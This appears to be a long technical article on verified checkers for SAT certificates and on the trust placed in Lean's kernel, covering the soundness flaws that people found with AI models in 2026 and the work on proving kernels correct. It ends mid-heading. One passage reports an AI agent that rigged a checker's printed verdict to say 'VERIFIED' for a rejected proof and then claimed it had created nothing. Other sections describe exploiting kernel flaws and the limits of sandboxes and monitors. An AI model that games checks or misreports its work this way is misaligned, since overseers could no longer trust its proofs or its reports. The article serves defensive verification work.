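Verified checkers for plain SAT are much more advanced, though early ones varied widely in speed. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues tested theirs on a certificate of 68,667 clauses from a famous colouring problem. The Rocq version took 8 minutes and 25 seconds. A version in another prover, ACL2, checked the clause additions in under 9 seconds, but it skipped a final comparison that took Rocq about 15 seconds. Lammich's *The GRAT Tool Chain* describes a verified checker paired with an unverified program that adds hints. Together they ran faster than the standard unverified tool on problems from the 2016 SAT competition.

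Newer checkers differ in how far the proof of correctness extends. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, note that a verified algorithm usually passes through an unverified code generator and compiler before it runs. Their checker, cake_lpr, avoids this with a verified compiler, so its theorem covers the machine code. The proof for Lammich's lrat_isa extends down to LLVM code, an intermediate form that many compilers turn into machine code. Its parser for the input file is also verified.

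Lean's core library contains an LRAT checker too. The tactic `bv_decide` uses it after turning each bit of a number into a variable and calling a SAT solver. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, built a tool called lrat-catcher that feeds certificates of any origin to this checker, and compared it with others on the same machine:

| Tool | Correctness proof covers | Time for 276 MB | Time for 58.7 GB | Result |
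|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | nothing | 2.8 s | 11 min | verdict |
| lrat_isa | LLVM code | 0.8 s | not tested | verdict |
| cake_lpr | machine code | 12.7 s | 43 min | verdict |
| lrat-catcher | function in Lean | 20.9 s | 54 min | Lean theorem |

The fastest checker in the table is a verified one, although it had the advantage of reading a more compact binary version of the certificate. Philipp reports another verified checker, written in Rust by AI agents. It is about as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread and takes 38% as long on eight. It was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr on certificates up to 150 MB, but its users have to trust the Rust compiler.

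The last column of the table shows the reason to accept Lean's slower time. To use a verdict in a Lean proof, someone has to add it as an axiom, whereas lrat-catcher produces a theorem that later proofs can cite.

### A theorem with 26 terabytes of certificates

Szeider's largest complete example is about colouring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue. The smallest n for which every colouring contains three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones is 312. Tanbir Ahmed computed this value in 2010, using 13.6 years of processor time.

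The Lean theorem covers both halves. For 311 numbers, Ahmed's colouring is enough, and Lean only has to check it. For 312, a function in Lean translates the problem into clauses, and a Lean proof shows that if the clauses are unsatisfiable, no such colouring exists. The solver then has to show that the clauses are unsatisfiable.

Szeider split that job into 909,558 cases to spread it over many machines. In the four-clause example, such a split could have two cases. One adds the clause x, and clauses 3 and 4 refute it. The other adds not-x, and clauses 1 and 2 refute it. A further certificate must show that no case is missing. It does this by refuting the claim that every case fails, which here consists of the clauses not-x and x. If someone forgot the second case, only the clause not-x would remain. That clause is satisfiable, so no valid certificate could refute it. A lemma in Lean combines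 the separate results into one theorem about the original formula.

The solver produced 25.9 terabytes of certificates in 4,045 hours of processor time, and importing them into Lean took 1,087 hours. Lean ran the checker as compiled code and accepted the result of each run as an axiom, so the theorem depends on 914,425 axioms besides the three standard ones. Szeider argues that a million of these axioms need no more trust than one, since they all rely on the same compiler and runtime. This is reasonable as long as the axioms don't contradict each other, but the axioms for a larger problem did contradict each other.

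Heule and Scheucher showed in *Happy Ending* (2024) that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Szeider solved this problem again and used lrat-catcher to pass 174 terabytes of certificates to Lean, in 312,418 cases, without a failure. But lrat-catcher reads certificates from a stream, which is represented in the logic by a constant. The version used for the hexagon had one constant for all the cases, so its axioms stated that the same stream refutes many different formulas. These axioms cannot all be true, and anything follows from contradictory axioms, so Szeider does not claim the theorem. The tool now creates a new constant for each import, but repairing the hexagon result would mean solving the problem again. The run is still good evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable, because the fault was in the step that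 turned the correct verdicts into statements of the logic.

Mathematicians now use this method for new results as well as old ones. *Biplanar graphs with independence number two are 9-colorable*, a 2026 paper on graph colouring, relies on a solver's refutations that Lean's checker has confirmed. The paper also describes an earlier Lean project on Keller's conjecture, which is about filling space with cubes. That project checked the refutations inside Lean only for dimensions up to 5. For dimensions 6 and 7 it used separate verified checkers, whose results were not part of the Lean theorem.

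### What certificates cost

The most obvious drawback is size. According to *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), the original certificates for Keller's conjecture took up 224 GB in binary DRAT. Szeider's LRAT certificates for just one of the three graphs involved took up 773 GB. Hints account for some of the difference, though the two computations also used different versions of the solver.

Few people store files like these. Szeider kept none of the 25.9 terabytes, so anyone who wants to recheck the certificates has to run the solver again. The certificate for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, the colouring problem on which Cruz-Filipe and colleagues tested their checkers, was almost 200 terabytes. The project page offered a 68 GB archive of the case split, but by August 2026 the link no longer worked.

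Checking the proof while the solver runs avoids having to store it. Converting a DRAT proof to a format with hints typically takes as long as solving, according to Lammich, but the solver CaDiCaL can now write one such format, LRAT, directly. Heule and Scheucher sent its output straight to cake_lpr, with little loss of speed. When Szeider did the same with Lean for the 58.7 GB certificate, the run took 18% longer than solving alone.

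Memory is another constraint. Loading a whole certificate into Lean takes about 16 GB of memory per gigabyte of certificate, and an older Lean command that builds an ordinary proof term ran out of memory on a 63 MB certificate. But most of a certificate soon becomes obsolete. In a 491 GB example, no more than 0.2% of all the added clauses were in use at once. Regularly clearing out deleted clauses cut lrat-catcher's memory use from 23 GB to under 4 GB, though it took 45% more processor time.

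That 63 MB certificate proves that ten pigeons don't fit into nine holes with one pigeon per hole. A person sees this by counting, but clauses about which pigeon is in which hole give the solver no direct way to count. Tan and colleagues explain that a stronger format called PR allows short certificates for such problems. In PR, a line can exclude a group of assignments if it includes instructions for turning any solution in that group into one outside it, much as a mathematician writes "without loss of generality". Researchers think it unlikely that RAT steps can do this briefly without introducing new variables. The checker cake_lpr accepts PR steps, but Lean's checker accepts only RAT, and Szeider had to switch off a CaDiCaL feature that introduces new variables.

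People can also do this kind of reasoning before the solver starts. *LeanCSP* (2026) proved in Lean that certain cases of one problem are symmetric, which reduced the certificate from 391 MB to 10 kB and the checking time from 183 seconds to 5 milliseconds. Somebody has to write that proof first, and the benefit is smaller when a problem has little symmetry. On a two-colour Ramsey problem, solving became less than twice as fast.

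A certificate format for SMT solvers can't reuse every kind of proof step from SAT. A RAT step relies on being able to change a variable's value freely, but if that variable stands for "n > 0", its value may depend on that of "n > 5". Philipp's certificate format for the SMT solver z3 therefore excludes RAT steps. Where z3 cannot yet justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, which always fails the check. If the refutation depends on a hole, the answer remains uncertified even if it is correct.

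### When an AI takes the solver's place

When an AI model writes a proof, the model corresponds to the solver, the formal proof to the certificate, and the proof assistant's kernel to the checker.

The validity of the theorem does not depend on the producer's honesty. Szeider calls a component trusted if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, and adversarial if a fault can at most make the build fail. A solver is adversarial in this sense, although it has no intentions. So is a model that writes proofs, whether its errors are accidental or deliberate. To test the classification, Szeider damaged certificates and the checker's saved states in thirteen ways, such as swapping two segments or killing the solver halfway through its run. Each time, the build failed and Lean produced no theorem.

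An AI can even write the checker. In Philipp's project, agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the LRAT checkers and their soundness proofs, and no human reviewed either. People reviewed the specifications, and the LRAT specification in the proof assistant Isabelle is 26 lines long. A kernel such as Lean's has more places for mistakes than an LRAT checker because it must handle types, recursive definitions and computation.

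Proof producers differ in how much they control. A SAT solver receives its formula from someone else, but it can still solve the wrong problem by accident. Philipp gave the SMT solver Sundance a script that assumes n = 1, withdraws the assumption, and then assumes n = 2. The script is satisfiable, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a valid proof that n cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted it. A checker can prevent this by reading the original script itself and comparing the certificate with it, but only if there is a formal original. An AI that translates an English conjecture into Lean and then proves the result has chosen the statement as well as the proof, so the kernel has nothing to compare the statement with.

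An AI can also search for faults in the checker. The unverified checker drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so it takes −010 as −8 and can find a contradiction where none exists. Ordinary software rarely writes numbers that way, but a system rewarded for getting its output accepted might do so.

Verifying the checker guarantees only what its soundness theorem covers. Philipp instructed AI agents to get false claims past the project's safeguards. Most refused or were stopped, but one changed the function that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. When a certain setting was on, the altered program printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had just rejected. The soundness theorem was still true, and the altered program still passed verification, because the theorem did not cover the printed text.

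## What must still be trusted, and what broke in 2026?

A proof assistant's verdict depends on much more than the theorem that its checker is sound. In May 2026, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero described a system in which AI provers write correctness proofs for cryptographic code (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*). They wrote that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. This assumes that the kernel and everything it runs on work correctly. That summer, people using AI models found faults in Lean's kernel, its runtime, its compiled library and an external checker.

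### The trusted base, layer by layer

The most basic thing to trust is Lean's logic. If its rules contradicted each other, even a perfectly written kernel would accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true, and from it a proof of anything. There is good evidence that the rules are consistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory similar to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms for inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore also give a contradiction in a set theory that mathematicians know well. Lean uses a different version of the type theory, so this result supports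 Lean's consistency but doesn't quite prove it.

The kernel's specification defines exactly which proofs it should accept. If the specification omits a necessary condition, a kernel can implement it correctly and still accept a false theorem, and other kernels written to the same specification will accept it too. A contributor to the Lean users' forum, recorded in the Zulip Chat Archive, called the type theory "a relatively well defined spec of sorts" and counted Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, as a large test suite. Because Mathlib consists of valid proofs, it is a good test of whether a kernel wrongly rejects proofs but a poor test of whether it accepts invalid ones.

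The kernel's code can depart from the specification. A missing check lets malformed expressions through, which may be harmless or may lead to False.

The kernel relies on a library called GMP for arithmetic on large whole numbers. If GMP got one multiplication wrong, the kernel would accept a false equation by computation, and that equation would contradict the laws of arithmetic.

A compiler turns the kernel's source into machine code, and a bad translation could drop a check. When a proof uses compiled evaluation, the compiler must also translate the evaluated program correctly. The runtime manages memory while this code runs, and a runtime fault can change data the kernel has already checked. Verifying these layers is hard partly because, according to the same forum discussion, the verification tools are usually built with an unverified compiler.

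If the operating system fails to keep programs apart, code that arrives with a proof can alter the checker's memory or files. A hardware fault could also turn a rejection into an acceptance, but an accidental fault would have to hit exactly the right place, and running the check again on another machine would almost certainly expose it.

Finally, the tool that reports the verdict must confirm that the accepted theorem is the one people asked for and that the proof uses no unexpected axioms. In January, James E Hanson got a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem past SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with the challenge statement (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

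### The flaws of July and August

A researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq in 2026 and none in Lean's official kernel. Other people using other models did find flaws in Lean's kernel, so the first search had not shown that the kernel was free of them.

Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel had failed to check whether one kind of definition used variables that nothing in the definition introduces. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting the flaw requires a hostile metaprogram to run in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is Lean code that builds definitions and proofs while Lean runs; every tactic is one. Such a hostile metaprogram could already cheat in more direct ways, so the flaw gave an attacker no new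 capability.

The next flaw was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The supposed disproof had no `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof, and both the official kernel and the external checker nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the flaw. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

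De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the episode to two unrelated mistakes. The official kernel mishandled nested inductive types, such as a tree defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. In that example, the kernel replaces the list of trees with an auxiliary type. If a type had an argument that it never used, the replacement dropped that argument before the kernel had checked it. nanoda did check such arguments, but it had a gap in how it checked expressions that take a field out of a structure. In Kumar's proof, the expression that the kernel never checked was one that nanoda wrongly accepted.

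Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw, and it had been fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean flaw, but Kumar's copy of nanoda was out of date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such flaws.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then ran an AI specialised in cybersecurity on the kernel, which led to fixes for six more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) classifies three of them as soundness flaws and one as a possible soundness flaw. The other two were not known to endanger any theorem.

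Later in August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove False, this time found with OpenAI's internal models. One came from how the kernel cached the results of definitional equality checks. The kernel's equality test can miss an equality, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. But the cache put expressions found equal into one group, so after the first two checks the kernel would also accept that a equals c. The result of a check therefore depended on which checks had come before it. An OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of False. The kernel now caches each pair separately.

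Another bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. If one proof of a proposition yielded the number 1 and another yielded 2, then 1 would equal 2. When the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as a non-proposition and allowed the extraction. It now rejects such expressions.

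The third was in the runtime, which counts the uses of each object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped round after about 4.3 billion uses, and the runtime could then free an object that was still in use. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), an attacker could extend this into a proof of False on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Boyer and Moore had guarded against this kind of overflow in INTERLISP decades earlier. Lean's counter now stops before it can wrap. In April of the same year, Claude had come across a buffer overflow in the runtime while testing verified code, according to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*.

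The August release also required GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because older versions can give wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. By default, the kernel no longer computes any number that takes more than 128 MB to store, which limits it to sizes at which GMP has been well tested.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. The logical definition and compiled version of one of Lean's string functions gave different results on an extremely large input. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how a proof that uses both versions can derive that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof relied on `native_decide`, and the usual extra axiom was visible. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's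 developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement between the two versions five days after the report.

| Release with the fix | Fault | Layer | Checking outside the original process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | stray variables in one kind of definition | kernel code | comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | unchecked arguments in nested types (Collatz) | kernel code | fooled comparator, and nanoda in an older version |
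| 10 August | six mistakes, three of them definite soundness flaws | kernel code, module system | one could fool comparator; nanoda caught all six |
| 21 August | equality answers that depended on earlier questions | kernel code | nanoda caught both exploits |
| 21 August | test for propositions | kernel code | fooled nanoda |
| 21 August | reference counter | runtime | kernels with a different runtime unaffected |
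| 14 September | string function | compiled library code | extra axiom visible |

Comparator, in the last column, is the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Not counting the string function, the release notes describe eight definite soundness flaws in Lean within about a month. None was in the logic, and someone writing ordinary proofs would have been very unlikely to hit any of them, because all eight need input that a person or program has built to trigger them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) says the three from late August matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for a project that checks only its own code. Unreviewed AI-written proofs come from an untrusted source, so Klaus and colleagues' claim is least safe in the case for which they made it.

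### Isolation and exported proofs

After the Collatz episode, some users proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could express such an attack. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker can skip the metaprogram and write Lean's compiled files directly, or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad expressions on its own.

The better defence is to separate the proof from the code that produced it. Comparator does this by compiling the submission in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, and exporting the definitions and proof terms as plain data. A fresh process then reads the data and runs the kernel. By then, any hostile code has stopped running. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that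 the kernel accepts it.

According to a copy of comparator's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, those guarantees hold only if, among other conditions, the kernel is correct, the sandbox works, and the user has not already compiled the solution, since compiling it could have let hostile code change the challenge file. The sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware. It also had a weakness, which users have to guard against with an extra setting until they have Linux 7.1. An older tool, lean4checker, rechecks Lean's compiled files, but according to Lean's guide to validating proofs, it doesn't validate their format, so a forged file may pass its check.

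Lean's developers had fixed five definite soundness flaws by 10 August. Isolation stopped three of them because they could not pass through an export. The other two could, and isolation cannot help when the exported proof itself exploits the kernel.

Isolating a large proof also takes a large machine. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of Lean. He put it in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files, but his computer soon ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory that Anthropic lent him.

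### Independent checkers

The remaining defence is to run other kernels on the exported proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that this is worth the trouble. Writing on 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing proof terms for another program to recheck to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down. With the Collatz proof, both the kernel and the independent checker failed.

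Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes found with Selsam's AI up to then. This weakens Paulson's point, since someone who receives a false proof needs only a checker that rejects it. But it does not quite refute the point, because Selsam's AI found the errors by attacking the official kernel, and nanoda only rejected the results afterwards.

Paulson also objects that Lean's kernel does too much. HOL and Isabelle construct nested data types outside the kernel from simpler principles, so a mistake in the construction code cannot by itself produce a false theorem. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In August, Breitner released lean-inductive-models, a tool that takes Lean partway toward this approach. It rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and includes ordinary Lean proofs that the result behaves as it should. The tool caught both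 exploits of the equality flaw.

Independent checkers protect better against accidents than against a determined search. If two checkers each accept one bad proof in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. But someone trying to get a bad proof accepted can find a flaw in each checker separately, then look for a proof that exploits both. The effort is closer to the sum of the two searches than to their product, although the flaws have to be compatible, as they were in Kumar's proof.

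Errors in different checkers are also often related. lean4lean derives from the official kernel's C++ code, and it shared the Collatz flaw. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in Rust, yet it accepted the same false proof as the official kernel when the test for propositions failed. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have that second flaw. Separate code lowers the chance of a shared mistake but doesn't rule it out, perhaps because two programmers can misread the same rule in the same way. If the specification is wrong, even careful programmers will all reproduce the error.

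Checkers can also share parts outside their own code. lean4lean is a Lean program, so it uses the same runtime as the official kernel. An exported proof includes some facts about its data types that Lean has already worked out, and a checker that trusts them can inherit an error in them. A Rust checker called kiota recomputes two kinds of these facts, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*. It gave no wrong answers in the Arena's tests, though it declined five.

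The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of such programs. It gives each checker valid proofs to accept, invalid ones to reject, and some corner cases with no expected answer. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accepted, then by how few valid ones they rejected, and last by speed. Lean's developers add exploits such as Kumar's to the tests, so that a flaw found in one kernel is tested for in all the others, but the tests cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has thought of.

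On 25 February, Breitner counted five checkers there, according to the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). By December there were 36, though they are not all independent, because some derive from others, as lean4lean does. Speeds vary greatly. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the input is a 5.9 GB export of all of Mathlib, which nano-lean checks in 63 seconds and Kiota in about 37 minutes.

Since October, Lean users have been able to run several checkers with one command, `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Its "paranoid" mode adds four more kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof of consistency. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas an ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer. De Moura acknowledges that external checking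 doesn't yet scale to the largest projects. One repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and Lean users have proposed libraries of more than a billion. Checkers will need a more compact export format and a way to check only what has changed.

### Would an AI exploit a flaw without being asked?

De Moura expects more episodes like the Collatz one because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted on the computer security site Openwall, 2026). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the worry that agents might do so on their own initiative as theoretical. As of 3 December, he had not seen any agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

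These views are compatible because de Moura is describing what models can do, and Breitner what they have done unasked. Selsam's models looked for flaws because that was their task. In a December 2025 message in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute also said that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean so far but might do so more often in future. Some of his examples were simpler than kernel flaws, such as placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem.

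Breitner is in a good position to hear of such cases, but only if someone notices them. If a system found a kernel flaw during training, it would be rewarded for using the flaw again, and its owners might not notice one bad step among millions of lines. They could still find it later, because a proof that depends on the flaw fails when rechecked with the repaired kernel. This is a reason to keep the exported proofs and recheck them after each fix.

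Breitner describes the discoveries of 2026 as "a short spike". The dates fit, since the fixes for all eight soundness flaws came out between 22 July and 21 August. The spike could mean that the models found most of the existing flaws, or only those that models of that generation could find.

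## Can a proof assistant's own kernel be proved correct?

Fixing the flaws of that summer did not show that no others remained. A soundness proof for the kernel could show this, because it would cover every input, including those nobody has thought to test. A kernel reads data and accepts or rejects it, so people can prove it sound in the same way as any other reflective checker. The difficulty is the size of the object language, since Lean's kernel reads the whole language in which its users write mathematics, while an LRAT checker reads lists of clauses.

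### What the proof must contain

Proving a kernel correct requires a definition of its logic, an interpretation of that logic, and an argument about the kernel's code. The definition gives the grammar of expressions and the rules that determine which types expressions have and which expressions are definitionally equal. The interpretation assigns a mathematical object to each expression so that the rules never lead from something true to something false. The argument about the code shows that the kernel accepts only what is true under the interpretation, either directly or by showing that it accepts only what the rules allow.

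Logicians often prove results about a logic's rules without verifying the code that implements them. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic universe*, proved in Isabelle that a calculus for higher-order logic is consistent, taking its basic objects to be the natural numbers of set theory. A program that implements this calculus could still have a bug.

Mario Carneiro gave Lean's logic a meaning in a 2019 thesis, which interprets every expression e as a set. Breitner writes this set as [e]. In outline:

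- A type of data, such as the natural numbers, becomes the set of its values.
- A function becomes a function between sets.
- A true proposition becomes a set with exactly one element, and a false proposition becomes the empty set.
- Every proof of a true proposition becomes that one element, which is why Lean can treat all proofs of the same proposition as equal.

A kernel makes two kinds of judgement, and a correctness proof must justify both. Whenever the kernel reduces e to e′, or decides that they are definitionally equal, [e] must equal [e′], where [e] is the set that represents the expression e. Whenever it gives e the type t, [e] must be a member of [t].

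Both obligations hold for the proof `rfl` of 2 + 2 = 4. The kernel computes 2 + 2 to 4, and [2 + 2] = [4] because both are the number four. The proposition is therefore true, so its set has one element, which `rfl` denotes. A faulty kernel that computed 2 + 2 to 5 would violate the first obligation. It would then accept `rfl` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, which violates the second because the set for that proposition is empty.

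A kernel that always meets both obligations is consistent. If it accepted some p as a proof of False, then [p] would be a member of [False]. But [False] is the empty set, so there can be no such p.

### Milawa, Candle and MetaRocq

Jared Davis built the prover Milawa for a 2009 doctoral thesis. It proves statements about Lisp functions, in the tradition of Boyer and Moore, and starts from a small checker that accepts only primitive steps. Davis used this checker to prove that a somewhat more capable one accepts only statements that have a primitive proof. Milawa then switched to the more capable checker, and Davis repeated the process until Milawa was a practical prover. These theorems compare one checker with another, so trusting the whole series requires trusting only the smallest checker. They do not show that the smallest checker's logic is sound.

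Davis and Magnus Myreen later filled that gap using HOL4. They defined Milawa's logic, proved it sound, and proved that the kernel's roughly 2,000 lines of Lisp follow it. They combined this with an earlier proof about a Lisp runtime to prove, at the level of x86 machine code, that every theorem Milawa prints when it runs on that runtime is true.

Candle (2022), the verified version of HOL Light, has a similar theorem for a logic that mathematicians use. Its kernel is written in CakeML, a dialect of the ML language with a verified compiler, and its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem exported by the compiled program is valid in higher-order logic. In provers of this family, users' tactics run in the same program as the kernel, so the proof had to show that no code a user types in can forge a theorem. But the logic is small, with ten rules of inference, and the kernel never has to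 compute to decide whether two types are equal.

Rocq's kernel has to compute, and so do the programs that imitate it. MetaRocq defines most of Rocq's logic inside Rocq, along with a type checker for it. According to Carneiro in *Lean4Lean*, MetaRocq proves that this checker accepts only well-typed expressions and is complete, meaning it doesn't reject valid ones. The work on MetaRocq also exposed a bug in Rocq.

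The MetaRocq proof assumes that computation on well-typed expressions always ends. It also takes as an axiom the part of the kernel that decides which recursive definitions to allow, and that part has been a source of soundness bugs in Rocq. According to Carneiro, MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some features of the real kernel.

### Lean4Lean

For Lean, Carneiro took the opposite approach, which was to build a checker with all the features of the real one first and then prove it correct. The checker, lean4lean, closely follows the official C++ code, doing the same things in the same order. It is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. On one processor thread, Carneiro measured 58.8 minutes for Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, compared with 44.5 minutes for the official kernel.

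The definition of the logic uses a simpler language than the kernel's, with six kinds of expression instead of twelve. Thirteen rules define a single relation, "e₁ and e₂ are equal and have type t". An expression has type t if it is equal to itself at that type. A separate definition relates each of the kernel's expressions to one in the simpler language. For example, the kernel stores 1,000 as a binary number, and the simpler language represents it as zero with "the next number" applied a thousand times.

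Many of the kernel's functions call one another in loops, but Carneiro found that every loop includes at least one of four functions. One decides whether two expressions are equal, two reduce expressions, and one works out types. Each has a specification. For example, if the equality function returns true, the two expressions must be provably equal under Lean's rules. The specifications cover only calls that return a result, because Lean's computations don't always end. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found an expression that Lean accepts and that reduces forever. lean4lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of a certain kind, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib.

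Carneiro found a soundness flaw in Lean before finishing the proof. Lean stores a short numerical summary with each expression so that the kernel can quickly check, for instance, whether the expression contains a free variable. Carneiro could not prove that a certain simplification preserves equality, because the summary had a fixed number of bits. On overflow, the code printed an error and continued with the value zero, which means that the expression has no variables. Working backwards from the failed proof, Carneiro wrapped a variable in about 17 million layers of a function that does nothing. Lean then treated the result as a constant, which led to a proof that two different universes, Lean's types of types, are the same.

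Lean's developers fixed the flaw by making the program crash on overflow. But Lean's definition of the summary still has a fixed number of bits, so the fact Carneiro's proof needs about it is false for some huge expressions, even though the program would crash before handling one. Carneiro acknowledges that the proof still relies on this false assumption.

Carneiro reports that all four functions satisfy their specifications, with several parts unfinished. The unfinished parts include inductive types (types that users define by listing the ways to build their values) and the function that adds a new definition to the kernel's store of accepted ones. The most significant gap is this last function, because nobody can use the kernel without it. Carneiro has proved only that lean4lean checks types correctly against a fixed store of definitions.

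Another gap is in the theory and concerns the injectivity of function types, the property that if A → D equals B → C, then A equals B. The proof needs this property when the kernel reduces (fun x : A => b) a, a function applied to an argument, by substituting a for x in b. This step is legitimate only if a has type A. The rules for application guarantee that the function has some type B → C and that a has type B. Because the function was written with inputs of type A, its type is also A → D for some D. Injectivity then implies that A equals B, so a has type A.

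The rule that equal function types have equal input types fails for ordinary, provable equality. Lean can prove that "every natural number yields a proof of False" and "every truth value yields a proof of False" are equal, because both are false propositions. Both are also function types, but their input types are different. For the rule to hold for definitional equality, definitional equality has to be stricter than provable equality, and somebody has to prove that it is strict enough.

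Carneiro thought the 2019 thesis had proved this property, but the proof contained an error. It sorted derivations into numbered levels to deal with typing and equality in turn. It relied on the claim that substituting an expression of level j into one of level i gives a result at the larger of the two levels, but the level can be as high as i + j. Carneiro therefore lists the property as a conjecture. The proof about the code depends on it, but the set-theoretic model doesn't, so the consistency of the logic was never in question. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), which translates Lean's logic into a framework for exchanging proofs between systems, has to assume a related property.

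The usual way to prove injectivity is to reduce both types until no reductions remain, then compare the results. This requires computation to end, and in Lean it may not. Even in logics where it does, Gödel's theorem prevents the logic from proving this about itself. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement by using domain theory, which gives meanings to programs whether or not they finish. The paper demonstrates the technique on a small type theory and explains how to extend it to more complex ones.

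In October, de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be complete within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it. Once finished, the proof will also be good evidence about the official kernel, because the two programs are so similar.

### A checker that justified each step

In July 2026, kernel flaws were turning up and the theory for lean4lean was still incomplete, so Breitner looked for a faster way to get a trustworthy checker. The first idea was a checker that would justify every step as it ran, so nobody would have to prove the checker correct. This applies the sceptical approach, familiar from SAT solvers, to the kernel.

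On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build this on top of nanoda, an existing checker written in Rust. The program contained a small LCF-style prover for set theory. Whenever the checker reduced e to e′, it also had to produce a theorem that [e] = [e′], and whenever it inferred a type, a theorem that [e] ∈ [t]. A bug in the checker would stop it from producing the required theorem. This design shows little about the checker in general, but anyone who trusts the small prover can rely on each proof that passes.

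After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. Some of the encodings were large, so building the set-theoretic statements and passing them around took a lot of extra work. The other obstacle was reducing a function applied to an argument, which also causes difficulty for lean4lean.

When an application has a type in a system of typing rules, one can ask which rules could have produced that type and conclude that the left part is a function and the right part a suitable argument. This is called rule inversion. It doesn't carry over to sets, because a value's membership in a set doesn't show how the value was produced. Suppose a function from natural numbers returns 7 for every input, and someone applies it to an object that is not a number. Set theorists often adopt the convention that a function applied outside its domain gives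 the empty set, which is also the usual encoding of 0. The misapplied function then has the value 0, which is a natural number, so checking that the value is a natural number doesn't reveal the error. But the reduction would replace the expression with 7, so [e] = [e′] would be false.

Before each such reduction, Breitner's checker therefore had to work out the types of the parts again and confirm that they matched. These checks are presumably unnecessary for getting the right answer, and are there only to make the proof possible. Breitner calls the extra work a "certification tax". The problem persisted after Breitner abandoned this checker and turned to proving one correct in advance.

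### Building every data type from five

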